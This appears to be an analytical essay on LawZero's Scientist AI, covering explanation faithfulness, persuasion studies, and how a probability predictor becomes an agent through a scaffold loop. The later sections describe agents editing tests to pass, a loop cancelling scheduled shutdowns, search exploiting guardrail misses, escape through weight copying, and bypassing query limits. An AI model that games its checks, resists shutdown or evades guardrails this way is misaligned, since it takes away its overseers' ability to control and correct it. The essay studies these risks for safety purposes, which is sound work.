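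The effort of checking seems to matter most. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with an AI's help over five studies. Explanations reduced blind acceptance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to verify. When checking with the explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze, people didn't bother to check. A highlighted path through a maze is close to an ideal explanation because anyone can trace it and see whether it hits a wall, but few reasons for a medical forecast are that easy to check.

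Companies may supply persuasive explanations even when they prove nothing, because such explanations can still do more good than harm on average. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and an explanation that proves nothing makes readers 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer. On average, they accept eight more right answers and two more wrong ones. The explanation is beneficial overall unless accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. This threshold is a/(1 − a), where a is the share of right answers, so it rises to 99 for a system that is right 99% of the time. As predictors get more accurate, persuasion alone looks better on average, and the harm is confined to rare errors that may be very large.

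The problem gets worse if the system has a hidden goal, because its errors would then occur where they served that goal. None of these experiments tested such a system. They used ordinary models that made ordinary mistakes, so they measure the problem that worries the FDA and can only suggest how large the problem might be with a hidden goal.

### A probability for every statement

Bengio and colleagues offer a compromise between a bare number and free prose, in which every statement in the explanation trace carries its own probability. With K sampled sets of statements, the final estimate is

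Q(y|x) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ Q(y | x, zₖ)

where each zₖ is a set of statements with their truth or falsehood drawn according to the predictor's probabilities.

With only one statement, the average can be worked out by hand. Suppose the drug from the earlier example has a 0.64 chance of working against a lung disease. The explanation trace contains the statement that the compound reduces inflammation in lung tissue, with a probability of 0.80. If that is true, the predictor gives the drug a 0.75 chance, and if it is false, 0.20. The total is

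0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.64

A scientist can do much more with these figures than with 0.64 alone. If she knows that another laboratory failed to reproduce the inflammation result, and thinks it only 30% likely to be true, she can substitute her own number and get 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.20, or about 0.37. If one of the ten steps in the proof sketch has a probability of 0.70 instead of 0.99, the chance that they all hold falls to about 0.64, and a mathematician knows which step to examine. Numbers attached to statements also leave less room for tone and emphasis than a persuasive paragraph does.

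This helps only if the trace reflects how the system reached its answer, a property called faithfulness. Ordinary chains of thought often lack it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints about the answer into test questions and, in cases where a model used the hint, checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. The hint appeared in the reasoning 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. In the other cases, a reader would have seen a plausible argument that left out what had decided the answer.

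Bengio and colleagues argue that their design would do better because the statements' probabilities feed into the final estimate, and training penalises probabilities that contradict one another. A reader should therefore be able to tell from the probabilities when a statement does not support the conclusion. They accept that the network might also hold knowledge it cannot express in words, which could affect the answer without appearing in the trace. An operator who uses the one-pass mode and adds an explanation afterwards would lose even this protection, because the statements would not have produced the number.

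They suggest ways to test part of this. Researchers could rephrase a statement, translate it or negate it, and check whether the predictor's probabilities are consistent. They could also compare its estimate that a claim is true with its estimate that somebody would make the claim. If the two always moved together, the predictor would have learned what people say instead of what is true. These tests can expose an incoherent trace, but a trace that passes them may still be incomplete.

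Consistency also doesn't determine which statements the trace includes. The trace could instead have included the statement that the dose is high enough to reach the damaged tissue, with a probability of 0.50. If the drug has a 0.90 chance when this is true and 0.38 when it is false, the total is again 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.38 = 0.64. A reader who sees only the statement about inflammation will probably be encouraged, and one who sees only the statement about the dose will probably be worried, even though every probability in both traces is the predictor's honest estimate. This is the same problem as with the two refusal letters, but with many more reasons to choose from.

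One remedy is to let users choose which reasons to examine. Someone who suspects the dose is too low can ask the predictor how likely the dose is to be sufficient, how likely the drug is to work if it is, and how likely the drug is to work if it isn't. The three answers take about 30 bits and contain no prose, so a probability-only system can offer this kind of explanation without widening its output. But this takes effort from users, who have to know what to ask. An expert might manage, but a patient, a loan applicant or an expert in a hurry would probably want the system to pick the reasons.

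### Definite answers and guesses

Many people would rather have a definite answer than a probability, even though it carries less information. When Bengio launched LawZero, TRT World reported that his system would give probabilities instead of definitive answers, and quoted him as saying that it has "a sense of humility". But someone deciding whether to take a drug would still have to turn a probability such as 0.64 into a yes or a no.

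The Scientist AI can do this with what Bengio and colleagues call a confidence classifier, which returns "True" if the probability is close enough to 1, "False" if close enough to 0, and "Unknown" otherwise. With thresholds at 0.05 and 0.95, the drug gets "Unknown". This output is narrower than a probability, at 1.6 bits, and in this case almost useless to the customer. If the operator lowers the upper threshold to 0.60, the same prediction becomes "True". The developer hasn't retrained the model or widened its output, but the customer now has a definite answer, which will be wrong about a third of the time.

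The design aims for epistemic caution, which limits how often the predictor is more confident than the evidence allows. For a tolerance ρ, the predictor fails if it gives a probability above 1 − ρ/2 when the correct Bayesian probability is below 1 − ρ, or makes the equivalent mistake near 0. With ρ = 0.1, an answer above 0.95 is a failure if the evidence supports less than 0.90. Bengio and colleagues show that such failures become vanishingly rare if training brings the predictor close enough to the Bayesian answer on the questions people actually ask, though unusual questions may still produce them. The result covers only the probabilities, so it does not protect a customer whose supplier has set the thresholds too low.

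Common ways of testing AI reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right then gains by guessing. They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence level announced in advance. A model that is right with probability p expects

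p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a mistake costs three points, and a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. A developer could choose t in the same way for a real customer, by asking how much worse a wrong answer is than none.

Testers could also report how often a model guesses when it cannot answer correctly, but that rate alone would not give the number of wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the rest. It gives 180 wrong answers and declines 120 times. Another answers 400 correctly and guesses on 5% of the rest, so it gives 30 wrong answers and declines 570 times. A customer who can easily check the answers may prefer the model that guesses more often, but a hospital may not.

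Guessing rates alone would be very weak evidence of what customers want, because buyers also care about price, speed and coding ability, and many may not know how often a model guesses. A company could provide better evidence by selling two versions of the same model, with thresholds set so that one often returned "Unknown" and the other rarely did, and publishing which version customers chose and whether they switched after a serious mistake.

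## Can a predictor refuse to write?

Once people have an answer and the reasons for it, they often need to write something, such as a letter, report, plan or program. A scientist who accepts the 0.64 for the drug still has to write the trial protocol. The scientist can get a draft from a chatbot in a minute, but not from an answer-only system.

### How much of the demand is for drafts?

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts. A language model sorted the messages, so no researcher read them. A message counts as "asking" if the user wants information or advice, "doing" if the user wants the model to produce something, and "expressing" if the user wants neither.

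| Messages | Asking | Doing | Expressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, May 2024 to June 2025 | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| All, late June 2025 | 51.6% | 34.6% | 13.8% |
| For work | 35% | 56% | 9% |

An answer-only system could serve at most the messages classed as asking, which are about half of all messages and 35% of those sent for work. The real share is probably much lower, because many of these questions need long answers. The study's examples of asking include who was president after Lincoln, which takes a few words to answer, and how to create a budget for the quarter, which takes a page. Tutoring makes up about 10% of all messages, and how-to advice another 8.5%. Requests for facts, products and recipes come closest to short questions. They made up about 24% of messages in mid-2025, so brief answers might satisfy around a quarter of consumer use.

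A probability-only system would serve even fewer people, because few of these questions are about whether something is true. In the earlier cost example, such a system could do 40 tasks in 100, which is a generous estimate for office work.

The number of doing messages rose more than fourfold in a year, to about 900 million a day, because total use grew almost sixfold. Their share fell during the study, from about 46% in July 2024, but that may not mean the pressure is easing. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers moved some of this work to coding tools that the study doesn't count.

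The pattern at work has continued. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reported that people were more than twice as likely at work as outside it to use ChatGPT to complete or create something. Outside work, asking was still the largest category. OpenAI's usage data, *Signals individual data*, exclude business accounts and the coding agent Codex, so they probably understate business and technical use.

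In about two-thirds of writing requests, the user asks the model to edit, translate, summarise or otherwise change text they supply. A restricted predictor could help with some of this. Given a letter of 25 sentences, it could identify the one most likely to offend the reader, using less than 5 bits. The user would still have to rewrite that sentence, and the predictor could not translate the letter into Spanish.

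### How a loop turns probabilities into text

Refusing to write is harder than it sounds, because the network inside a chatbot doesn't write either. Chatterji and colleagues describe a language model as a function that takes a string of words and returns a probability for every possible next token. Ordinary code does the rest:

1. Give the network the text so far.
2. Get a probability for each token that could come next.
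3. Pick one at random, so that a token with probability 0.70 comes up 70% of the time.
4. Add it to the text and start again, stopping when the pick is an end marker.

After "The trial will enrol 200", the network might give "patients" a probability of 0.70, "adults" 0.15 and all other tokens a combined 0.15. If "adults" is drawn, the network next receives "The trial will enrol 200 adults" and returns probabilities for the next token. A token averages about three-quarters of a word, so a 500-word draft takes about 670 rounds. Developers also train the network to produce replies that people rate highly, but it still outputs probabilities, which the loop must still turn into text.

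The Scientist AI's predictor only judges whether statements about the world are true, but these can include statements about what people write, such as "The next word of the protocol is 'patients'." Its training data consist largely of records of who said what, but LawZero has yet to build a full-scale predictor, so nobody knows how well it would predict wording. If it predicted wording well, a customer could build a loop that uses it to write text one word at a time, without the developer's help.

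### Rebuilding a draft from narrow answers

A 500-word draft has about 3,000 characters. At Shannon's estimate of about one bit per character, it holds about 3,000 bits of information, so in principle the answers to about 3,000 well-chosen yes-or-no questions could recover it.

A question is well chosen if "yes" and "no" are equally likely. To find such questions, the user can treat all possible drafts as an alphabetical list, each with a probability from a free language model. The first question is whether the draft comes before the point that divides the total probability in half. Each later question divides the remaining probability in the same way. A typical draft starts with a probability of about 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰, so about 3,000 halvings single it out. Nobody has to write out the list, because software can work through the draft one character at a time.

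This method needs a definite draft to find, such as an existing document or the text produced by a rule like "always take the likeliest next word". Without such a draft, an honest system would keep answering "Unknown", because no particular draft is likely.

Asking for next-word probabilities is simpler. The free model suggests 20 plausible words, the predictor gives each a probability, and the user's code picks one and repeats the process for the next word. The table compares the number of queries.

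| What the system returns | What the user does | Queries for 500 words |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Halves the remaining probability each time | 3,000 |
| Yes or no | Finds each character among 32 symbols, without knowing which are likely | 15,000 |
| One probability | Scores 20 candidates for each word | 10,000 |
| A probability for every possible next token | Runs the ordinary loop | 670 |

At 100 queries a second, the slowest method takes two and a half minutes. Rounding the probabilities wouldn't help much, since the user mainly needs to know which words are more likely than others.

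The rebuilt text can be deceptive even if every probability is accurate. If a user asks which word a skilled fraudster would write next, an accurate predictor gives accurate probabilities, and the loop turns them into skillfully fraudulent text. Bengio and colleagues intend the predictor to model other people's deception, because otherwise it could not forecast what those people will do. A guardrail that checked each probability separately would not flag a 0.70 chance of the word "patients", so the guardrail would have to judge the draft as a whole. It can do so here because each query has to include the text so far.

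### Limits that would stop it

An operator could refuse questions about wording. A filter should catch most of them, since thousands of queries containing the same growing draft are easy to recognise. Refusing them would also affect honest users, such as a historian asking who wrote an anonymous pamphlet, a company checking whether an email is spam, or a trader asking whether a central bank's next statement will mention inflation.

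The filter wouldn't stop users from getting the content of a draft. A trial protocol consists largely of decisions, such as the dose, the number of patients and the length of treatment. A scientist could ask the predictor 40 questions about these and give the answers to a free language model to write up. Blocking those questions would make little sense, because the predictor is meant to answer them.

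A second limit is on the number of queries. At 100 a day, a draft that needs 10,000 queries would take 100 days. But a chemist screening 5,000 compounds would need 50 days, and a predictor that checks an agent's actions would reach the cap by midday. The cap also has to apply to each person rather than each account, which raises the question of who may query the predictor.

An operator could sell access only to customers it has vetted, under a contract that forbids rebuilding text from the predictor's outputs. This makes extra accounts harder to open and lets the operator sue customers who break the contract. But it shuts out students and small companies, and people must identify themselves before asking about, say, a disease. It also selects for customers who want drafts. Among ChatGPT users in management and business jobs, writing accounts for 52% of work messages.

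A filter on wording, a cap and vetting could together stop most wholesale rebuilding. These measures matter most for text that other systems refuse to write or can't write as well. Nobody would send a predictor 10,000 queries for an ordinary letter when a rival's chatbot can write it in 670 rounds of its own loop. Most of the commercial pressure will come from customers who want one product with a chatbot's fluency and the predictor's judgement.

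### Letting another model write

A developer can offer that product without letting the predictor write. A separate language model (the generator) writes several drafts, the predictor scores each one, and the scaffold releases the highest-scoring draft. Engineers call this best-of-n selection. The Scientist AI already does something similar internally, with the Explainer proposing statements and the predictor evaluating them.

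Suppose a company wants a letter inviting patients to join the drug trial. The generator writes four drafts, and the predictor answers two questions about each.

| Draft | Chance that every claim is accurate | Chance that the reader enrols |
|---|---|---|
| A: lists the benefits and all known side effects | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| B: leaves out the rarer side effects | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| C: calls the drug a breakthrough | 0.40 | 0.45 |
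| D: falsely says that places are running out | 0.10 | 0.60 |

If the company selects for enrolment, it sends D. The predictor has written nothing, and all eight numbers may be its best estimates, but its predictions about what sways patients have determined which letter they receive. In the same way, a program that only rates chess moves plays chess once someone makes the moves it rates highest.

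Selecting for accuracy gives B, which is not ideal either. B scores higher than A because it makes fewer claims that could be wrong. To get A, the company has to ask whether the letter includes everything a patient needs to know, and someone has to think of that question beforehand.

Selection can also favour text that the generator rarely writes. Suppose one letter in 1,000 contains a trick that beats every honest letter on enrolment. A company that requests a single letter has a 0.1% chance of getting one with the trick. If it requests 1,000 and sends the one with the highest score, the chance that it sends one with the trick is 63%.

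Bits measure how much the predictor can contribute. A draft contains about 3,000 bits. Choosing among four drafts conveys at most 2 of them, and choosing among 1,000 conveys about 10. If the scaffold picks the best of 16 versions of each sentence, the predictor can contribute up to 100 bits to a 25-sentence letter. If it picks among 20 candidates for each of 500 words, the limit is about 2,200 bits, and the process is then the word-by-word method from the earlier table. Developers can increase the predictor's contribution in small steps, each of which is likely to improve the product.

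The safety argument for the predictor itself holds as long as the training stays consequence-invariant, but a company could easily break that condition. Suppose it tests two versions for a month and keeps the one whose selected letters bring in more patients. The company has then chosen a predictor for its effects on people, even though nobody changed the training code or widened an output.

The limit on hidden messages from the predictor also holds as long as it chooses among only a few drafts. An unsafe predictor that picks one of four drafts can hide at most 2 bits in each letter.

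The argument doesn't cover the generator. If it is an ordinary chatbot, trained on user approval, it may flatter or mislead anywhere in the text. The argument also doesn't show that the combined system is free of goals, because the scaffold now chooses text for its predicted consequences, with enrolment as the goal. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to use predicted consequences through explicit criteria that people can audit, but they mainly have safety conditions in mind. An auditor could at least read the instruction to maximise enrolment and object to it, whereas a similar preference in an ordinary chatbot might be hidden in the network.

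A guardrail can check each draft before release, but repeated attempts weaken it. If it misses 1% of harmful drafts, and the misses are independent, a generator has an 87% chance of getting one through in 200 tries. With a limit of five tries, the chance is about 5%. The limit also causes some honest users to be refused, since a harmless draft on a delicate subject may need several attempts too.

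### What free text adds to the risk

One reason to keep a powerful system from writing freely is that prose can persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first two, AI models argued for positions on British policy and moved people's agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an unrelated chat. The models beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to an AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser increased it by about 7 pence.

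In one of the tests, the researchers narrowed the AI's output from 294 words per message to about 55 and made it wait about 90 seconds before sending each message. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, which put it level with debaters who had practised against the AI. About 70% of the effect remained with about a fifth of the words. Length and speed changed together, so the test can't separate their effects.

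The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far people's views moved. Under the limit, that number fell from about 37 to 12. The number of accurate claims predicted the movement less well, and people could hardly tell which claims were false. An honest predictor that removed false claims from a draft might therefore make it more truthful without making it much less persuasive.

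A draft is usually a single message rather than a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations with two models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a fixed message written by AI. By that measure, a drafted message has roughly two-thirds of the persuasive effect of a conversation, but it can also reach people who never chose to talk to an AI.

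When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, an initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

So far, covert persuasion by a chatbot seems much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an argument.

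The result is reassuring about today's chatbots on a political topic. It is weaker evidence about a writing assistant that slants the user's own drafts, a much more capable system that could choose when to act, or a decision the user has already asked an AI to help with.

There is little evidence about AI persuasion outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the ability measured in studies has not translated into real-world persuasion. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that it probably hasn't, but warns that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

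These experiments all tested messages or conversations, not single probabilities. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, a bare 0.90 should persuade much less than a page of argument, though a reader who already trusts the system may be persuaded by the number alone. The experiments give some support for limiting length when a developer allows text. But a limit would restrict the wrong products most, since 55 words are far too few for a trial protocol but plenty for a letter asking for money.

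## How does a predictor become part of an agent?

A scientist with a finished protocol still has to persuade clinics to join the trial, order the drug and pay for it. A predictor can't do any of this, but a short program can use the predictor's probabilities to choose an action and then carry it out. Tallinn described such a program in 2011, and a company that sends whichever draft scores highest is already running a simple version.

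### The loop

Suppose the goal for the week is to get a clinic to sign up for the trial. The scaffold takes four steps:

1. List possible actions. An ordinary language model can write the list.
2. Ask the predictor how likely the goal is if the scaffold takes each action.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability, for example by sending an email.
4. Add the result to the record and start again.

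In symbols, the scaffold computes

next action = argmaxₐ Q(G | c, do(a))

where G is the goal, a is a candidate action and c is the record so far. If the clinic replies that its ethics board meets once a month, that reply goes into c, and next week's probabilities take it into account.

When a scaffold uses a predictor to choose actions, the predictor keeps the same weights, receives the same kind of question and returns the same kind of number. A cap on the size of each answer would not stop the scaffold, because each probability takes only 10 bits, or 30 bits per round for three candidate actions. Someone who inspected only the predictor could not tell whether a query came from a curious scientist or from a scaffold about to act on the answer.

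The predictor keeps no memory between queries, but the loop also weakens this protection, because the scaffold stores the record and sends it with every new question.

The "do" in the formula matters because an agent needs to know what its visit would cause. Clinics that get a second visit from a drug company may sign up more often than others, partly because companies go back to clinics that have already shown interest. The visit is then good evidence that a clinic will sign, even if visiting a clinic picked at random would achieve little. Bengio and colleagues require their predictor to handle questions about interventions because the guardrail depends on them. The guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how likely a harm is if the system takes an action, and the loop uses it to estimate how likely a goal is in the same way. A developer therefore can't remove the ability the loop relies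 on without also disabling the guardrail.

In their 2025 paper, LawZero's Bengio and colleagues warned that someone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and telling it what happened after each action. They wanted technical guardrails, security around the system and laws to prevent dangerous uses.

### Adding a guardrail

The guardrail measures in log-odds how much releasing an answer, rather than abstaining, would raise the chance of a named harm, H. The log-odds of a probability p, written logit p, are ln(p/(1 − p)), so an even chance has log-odds of 0 and a 1% chance has log-odds of about −4.6. The rule in the 2026 paper uses

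rise = logit Q(H | c, do(release)) − logit Q(H | c, do(noprediction))

and counts a negative result as zero. The scaffold withholds the answer if the rise is at or above a threshold, α. In an agent, the release becomes an action, and a cautious default such as doing nothing takes the place of "noprediction".

For the clinic, suppose H is a leak of patients' medical records. Even if the scaffold does nothing, there is a 1% chance of a leak for other reasons.

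| Action | Chance the clinic signs | Chance of a leak | Log-odds of a leak | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.01 | −4.60 | 0 |
| Send a standard letter | 0.2 | 0.01 | −4.60 | 0 |
| Send a summary of earlier patients' results | 0.5 | 0.02 | −3.89 | 0.70 |
| Search hospital records and send a list of eligible patients | 0.7 | 0.2 | −1.39 | 3.21 |

Without a guardrail, the loop searches the hospital records. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail blocks the search, and the loop sends the summary, the remaining action most likely to succeed.

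A threshold of 1 lets an action multiply the odds of harm by about 2.7. An action can therefore raise a 1% chance of a leak to just under 2.7%, and a 30% chance to nearly 54%. The rule allows a much larger rise in probability when harm is already fairly likely than when it is rare.

The check also depends heavily on the default. If hackers were already attacking the hospital and doing nothing carried a 20% chance of a leak, searching the records would show no rise in risk and would pass. Bengio and colleagues assume that abstaining is the cautious choice, and accept that the threshold needs separate analysis when it isn't. Agents often cannot safely do nothing. A driverless car on a motorway can't stop making decisions, and a program that quits halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

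### Small risks that add up

The threshold α applies to one release at a time. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit, A_safe, on how much the whole deployment may raise the log-odds of harm compared with a system that always abstains. Releases that each meet the threshold can together exceed this limit.

Suppose the loop sends a summary to a new clinic every week, and each summary raises the log-odds of a leak by 0.70. The guardrail compares each week's action with doing nothing from that point on, so the baseline already includes the risk from earlier weeks. If these increases add up, the chance of a leak rises from 1% to 25% after five weeks and 92% after ten, and the guardrail never blocks anything.

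The designers could instead treat A_safe as a limit on the total risk of all the steps. They could divide it equally among the steps, or let the loop use it as needed and stop taking risks when none is left. Bengio and colleagues mention both options but leave the details to future work, because someone first has to establish how the risks of separate steps combine in a particular deployment. The table assumes that these risks add up, that the total limit is 1 over ten weeks, and that the chances of success stay the same from week to week.

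| Rule | What the loop does | Average weeks until a clinic signs |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | Searches records every week | 1.4 |
| Threshold of 1 on each action | Sends a summary every week | 2 |
| Total of 1, spent as needed | Sends one summary, then letters | 3.5 |
| Total of 1, split equally | Sends letters every week | 5 |

The averages do not take the ten-week cutoff into account. In these averages, limiting the whole deployment reduces speed far more than limiting each action. A company that advertises a guardrail could mean any of the last three rows, and few customers would know which one to ask about.

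### What the 2026 theorem covers

The theorem in the 2026 paper is about the predictor behind its guardrail, not about a loop like this one. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe. The theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

As before, R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained networks with similar error, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C_bad were a billion instead, the bound would be 1, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

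The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the result depends almost entirely on its conditions. The theorem requires that a single finite C_bad hold for every level of error and every step of training, and that training never produce a kind of network that was impossible at the start. The bound is reassuring only if the product of C_bad and R_shell is also small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors, and that C_bad is small because consequence-invariant training provides no signal towards those errors. They don't prove either claim for a real system. They suggest that researchers search for dangerous predictors among networks with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

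The wider safety case has two more conditions. The first is that nobody has engineered the data or the prior to steer the system towards harm. The second is that the guardrail is adequate even with a perfect predictor, so that a deployment using the exact Bayesian probabilities stays within A_safe. The clinic example fails the second condition if A_safe is 1, because the chance of a leak would reach 92% even if every probability in the example were correct.

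A simpler result doesn't depend on the claim about C_bad. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the Bayesian answer, and if the guardrail is adequate for that answer, the trained system becomes safe too. This holds only in the limit, so it doesn't show how safe a system is at any particular stage of training.

Bengio and colleagues leave out misuse by people, the safety of agentic scaffolds, attacks through hostile queries, and deployments in which several predictors interact. An agent would ordinarily face the last two, since it reads web pages written by strangers and may work alongside many copies of itself. The design may help with hostile web pages, since it would record "ignore previous instructions" as something a stranger wrote rather than treat it as an instruction. Bengio and colleagues expect only partial protection from this.

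Leaving out agentic scaffolds matters because the argument for a small R_shell assumes that dangerous errors are accidental, not selected by a search. A scaffold's loop searches for actions that score well, so it will find the guardrail's errors if the harmful actions that the guardrail misses score best. Suppose the loop considers 50,000 actions, of which 500 are harmful shortcuts more likely to succeed than any honest action. If the guardrail misses one harmful action in 1,000, and the misses are independent, there is a 39% chance that at least one shortcut gets through and the loop chooses one. Considering more actions makes the agent more capable, but it also makes a harmful choice more likely.

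In a conversation with Wiblin in April 2026, Bengio said he believes the predictor can become a capable agent and keep its guarantees. He may be right, but the theorem does not prove this, and he and his colleagues have not yet published a proof that does. Their July 2026 paper still lists safety cases for agentic scaffolds as future work.

### Goals inside the network and goals outside it

LawZero keeps goals out of the predictor because of what happens when developers train them into a network. In his September 2026 essay, Bengio traces the misbehaviour of current agents to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals and picks up patterns that carry those goals. In the second, developers use reinforcement learning to reward correct reasoning, completed tasks and behaviour that human raters approve of, although the raters never spell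 out everything they want.

The result is a system that behaves as if it had goals that nobody wrote down. Staying in operation and gaining control over its surroundings help with almost any goal, so a system that is good at finding ways to reach its goals tends to find these two as well. Bengio says that larger models trained for longer are better at this kind of search, and he expects the misbehaviour to get worse unless developers change how they train them. He offers these explanations as hypotheses. They fit the recent incidents, but nobody has yet compared a large agent built on a Scientist AI predictor with an equally capable agent trained in the usual way.

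In the loop, the goal is a line of text in the scaffold, the separate code that LawZero wants to handle all actions. An auditor can read the goal, see which actions the loop considered and check the probability of each. It is much harder to read an ordinary agent's goal from its weights.

A written goal can still be a bad one. TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026), an Italian summary of the essay, describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents reportedly worked out how to change the files or programs that determined whether they had succeeded. Bengio connects this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people or machines try to maximise it.

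A loop could also game its goal with a perfectly honest predictor. Suppose the goal is "the software passes its tests". The predictor might give this a 0.60 chance if the loop tries to fix the bug and 0.99 if it edits the tests. Both numbers are accurate, and the loop edits the tests because that has the higher chance. But a predictor that estimates what is true allows a better goal, "the bug is gone", which might have a 0.55 chance after an attempted repair and 0.01 after an edit to the tests. Reinforcement learning needs a way to measure success and give rewards, whereas the loop can use a statement that nobody measures. This is an advantage, provided the predictor understands the statement as its author meant it.

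The loop can also behave as if it had a goal of staying on. Suppose its operators shut it down every Friday for a review, and the chance of signing a clinic by the end of the month is 0.60 with the shutdowns and 0.80 without them. If cancelling the shutdowns is on the list of actions, the loop chooses it, even though the predictor has no goal of staying on and nobody gave the system one.

A guardrail can stop this only if the designers have identified it as a harm and described it well. The 2026 paper gives escape from human oversight as one example, which includes copying the system's weights to an outside server and persuading operators to turn off monitoring. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm that withstood strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their theorem doesn't require a perfect definition, but an agent needs a much better one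 than the theorem does, because it tests the definition every time it searches for an action.

### When the best plan is an agent

So far a person has decided to build the loop. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong argued that the tool itself could recommend building it. If someone asks the tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have, such as money, energy and social influence, the AI is one of those resources and may be better at the job than any of the others. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter.

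The plan may not be presented as a way to create an agent. Armstrong suggested that it could turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or copy the tool's software into an agent's design. It could also arrange for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

One reader objected that a tool told to do a limited task and stop would not create an agent, because the agent would keep acting after the task was done. Armstrong answered that the instruction to stop limits only the tool, and the plan it suggests can still describe something that continues. Another reader compared the problem to building bridges in an earthquake zone, where engineers estimate the risk and add a safety margin. This works because engineers know a lot about earthquakes and steel, but nobody has comparable knowledge of a planner cleverer than its users. Armstrong accepted that he had shown the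 effect only in a toy example, and that the real question was how far it generalises.

The argument applies less directly to a system that returns only probabilities, because someone else has to list the plans, but the predictor would still give its actual estimate for each one. If an operator asks how likely the trial is to finish on time, the answer might be 0.40 under a human manager and 0.75 with the predictor running the trial through a loop. The word "want" in Armstrong's title is therefore stronger than the argument needs, since accurate forecasts can give the owner a good reason to remove the forecaster's restrictions even if the forecaster has no preference about it.

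A reader of Armstrong's post asked how to keep people from making a tool more like an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This kind of gradual change is closer to how a company works than Armstrong's dramatic planner is. The clinic loop might begin by drafting emails for approval, then send routine ones by itself, and later approve small payments, without anyone having to decide to build an agent.

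### Critics of the Scientist AI

When Bengio and colleagues presented their 2025 paper on LessWrong, one reader liked its direction but objected that it drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. The reader argued that a network trained to classify chess moves by quality would become a player as soon as somebody labelled its outputs "moves". The reader also doubted that having a unique correct answer gave much protection, because several models of the world might fit the data and each give a consistent set of answers. A very capable system could then pick the set it preferred.

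The 2026 paper partly answers the second point. The Bayesian target weighs all the models that fit the data, so the ideal predictor has no choice to make. But a real network only approximates that target, so it could still have the freedom the reader worried about.

A defender replied to the first point by placing systems on a spectrum. One end is a system that developers train on a company's share price, with many actions a second over several years. Training would select it for its ability to push the world towards an outcome, and it would almost certainly be a powerful agent. Today's language models fall between the two ends, because their reinforcement learning rewards outcomes over shorter periods and with less contact with the outside world. The other end is a system whose training signal depends only on its answers and never on what they cause. Developers might still turn such a system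 into an agent, but the defender thought it important that they would have a choice. The critic accepted the spectrum but doubted that developers could easily choose not to make an agent, and expected nearly all the proposed safeguards to fail once a system had superhuman abilities. The critic also thought that a model trained to predict deceptive agents might itself become deceptive.

Another participant pointed out that training without outcomes might need more computing power to reach the same ability, and that the extra computing power might bring back some agency. Without experiments, nobody knows whether this would outweigh the agency removed by training without outcomes. Competition makes the question more important, because customers will compare products of similar ability rather than products with similar training costs.

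A stronger objection was that anyone who acts on a system's advice has already made it an agent. The defender replied with a test. Suppose a user tells the system in advance that they will do the opposite of whatever it recommends. An agent pursuing a certain outcome will change its recommendation to get that outcome anyway. A predictor's estimate of the probability that the drug works will stay at 0.64, because the user's plans don't affect the chemistry. So acting on a predictor's answers doesn't give it an agent's most worrying property, which is that it chooses its outputs to bring about an outcome.

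The test gives a different result for the whole loop. If a clinic starts ignoring letters, the loop detects this and tries something else, because it selects every action for its effect on the goal. The defender conceded that a scaffold with feedback could in principle produce dangerous agency, just as long-term reinforcement learning can. Both sides seem to be right, one about the predictor and the other about the product a company would sell.

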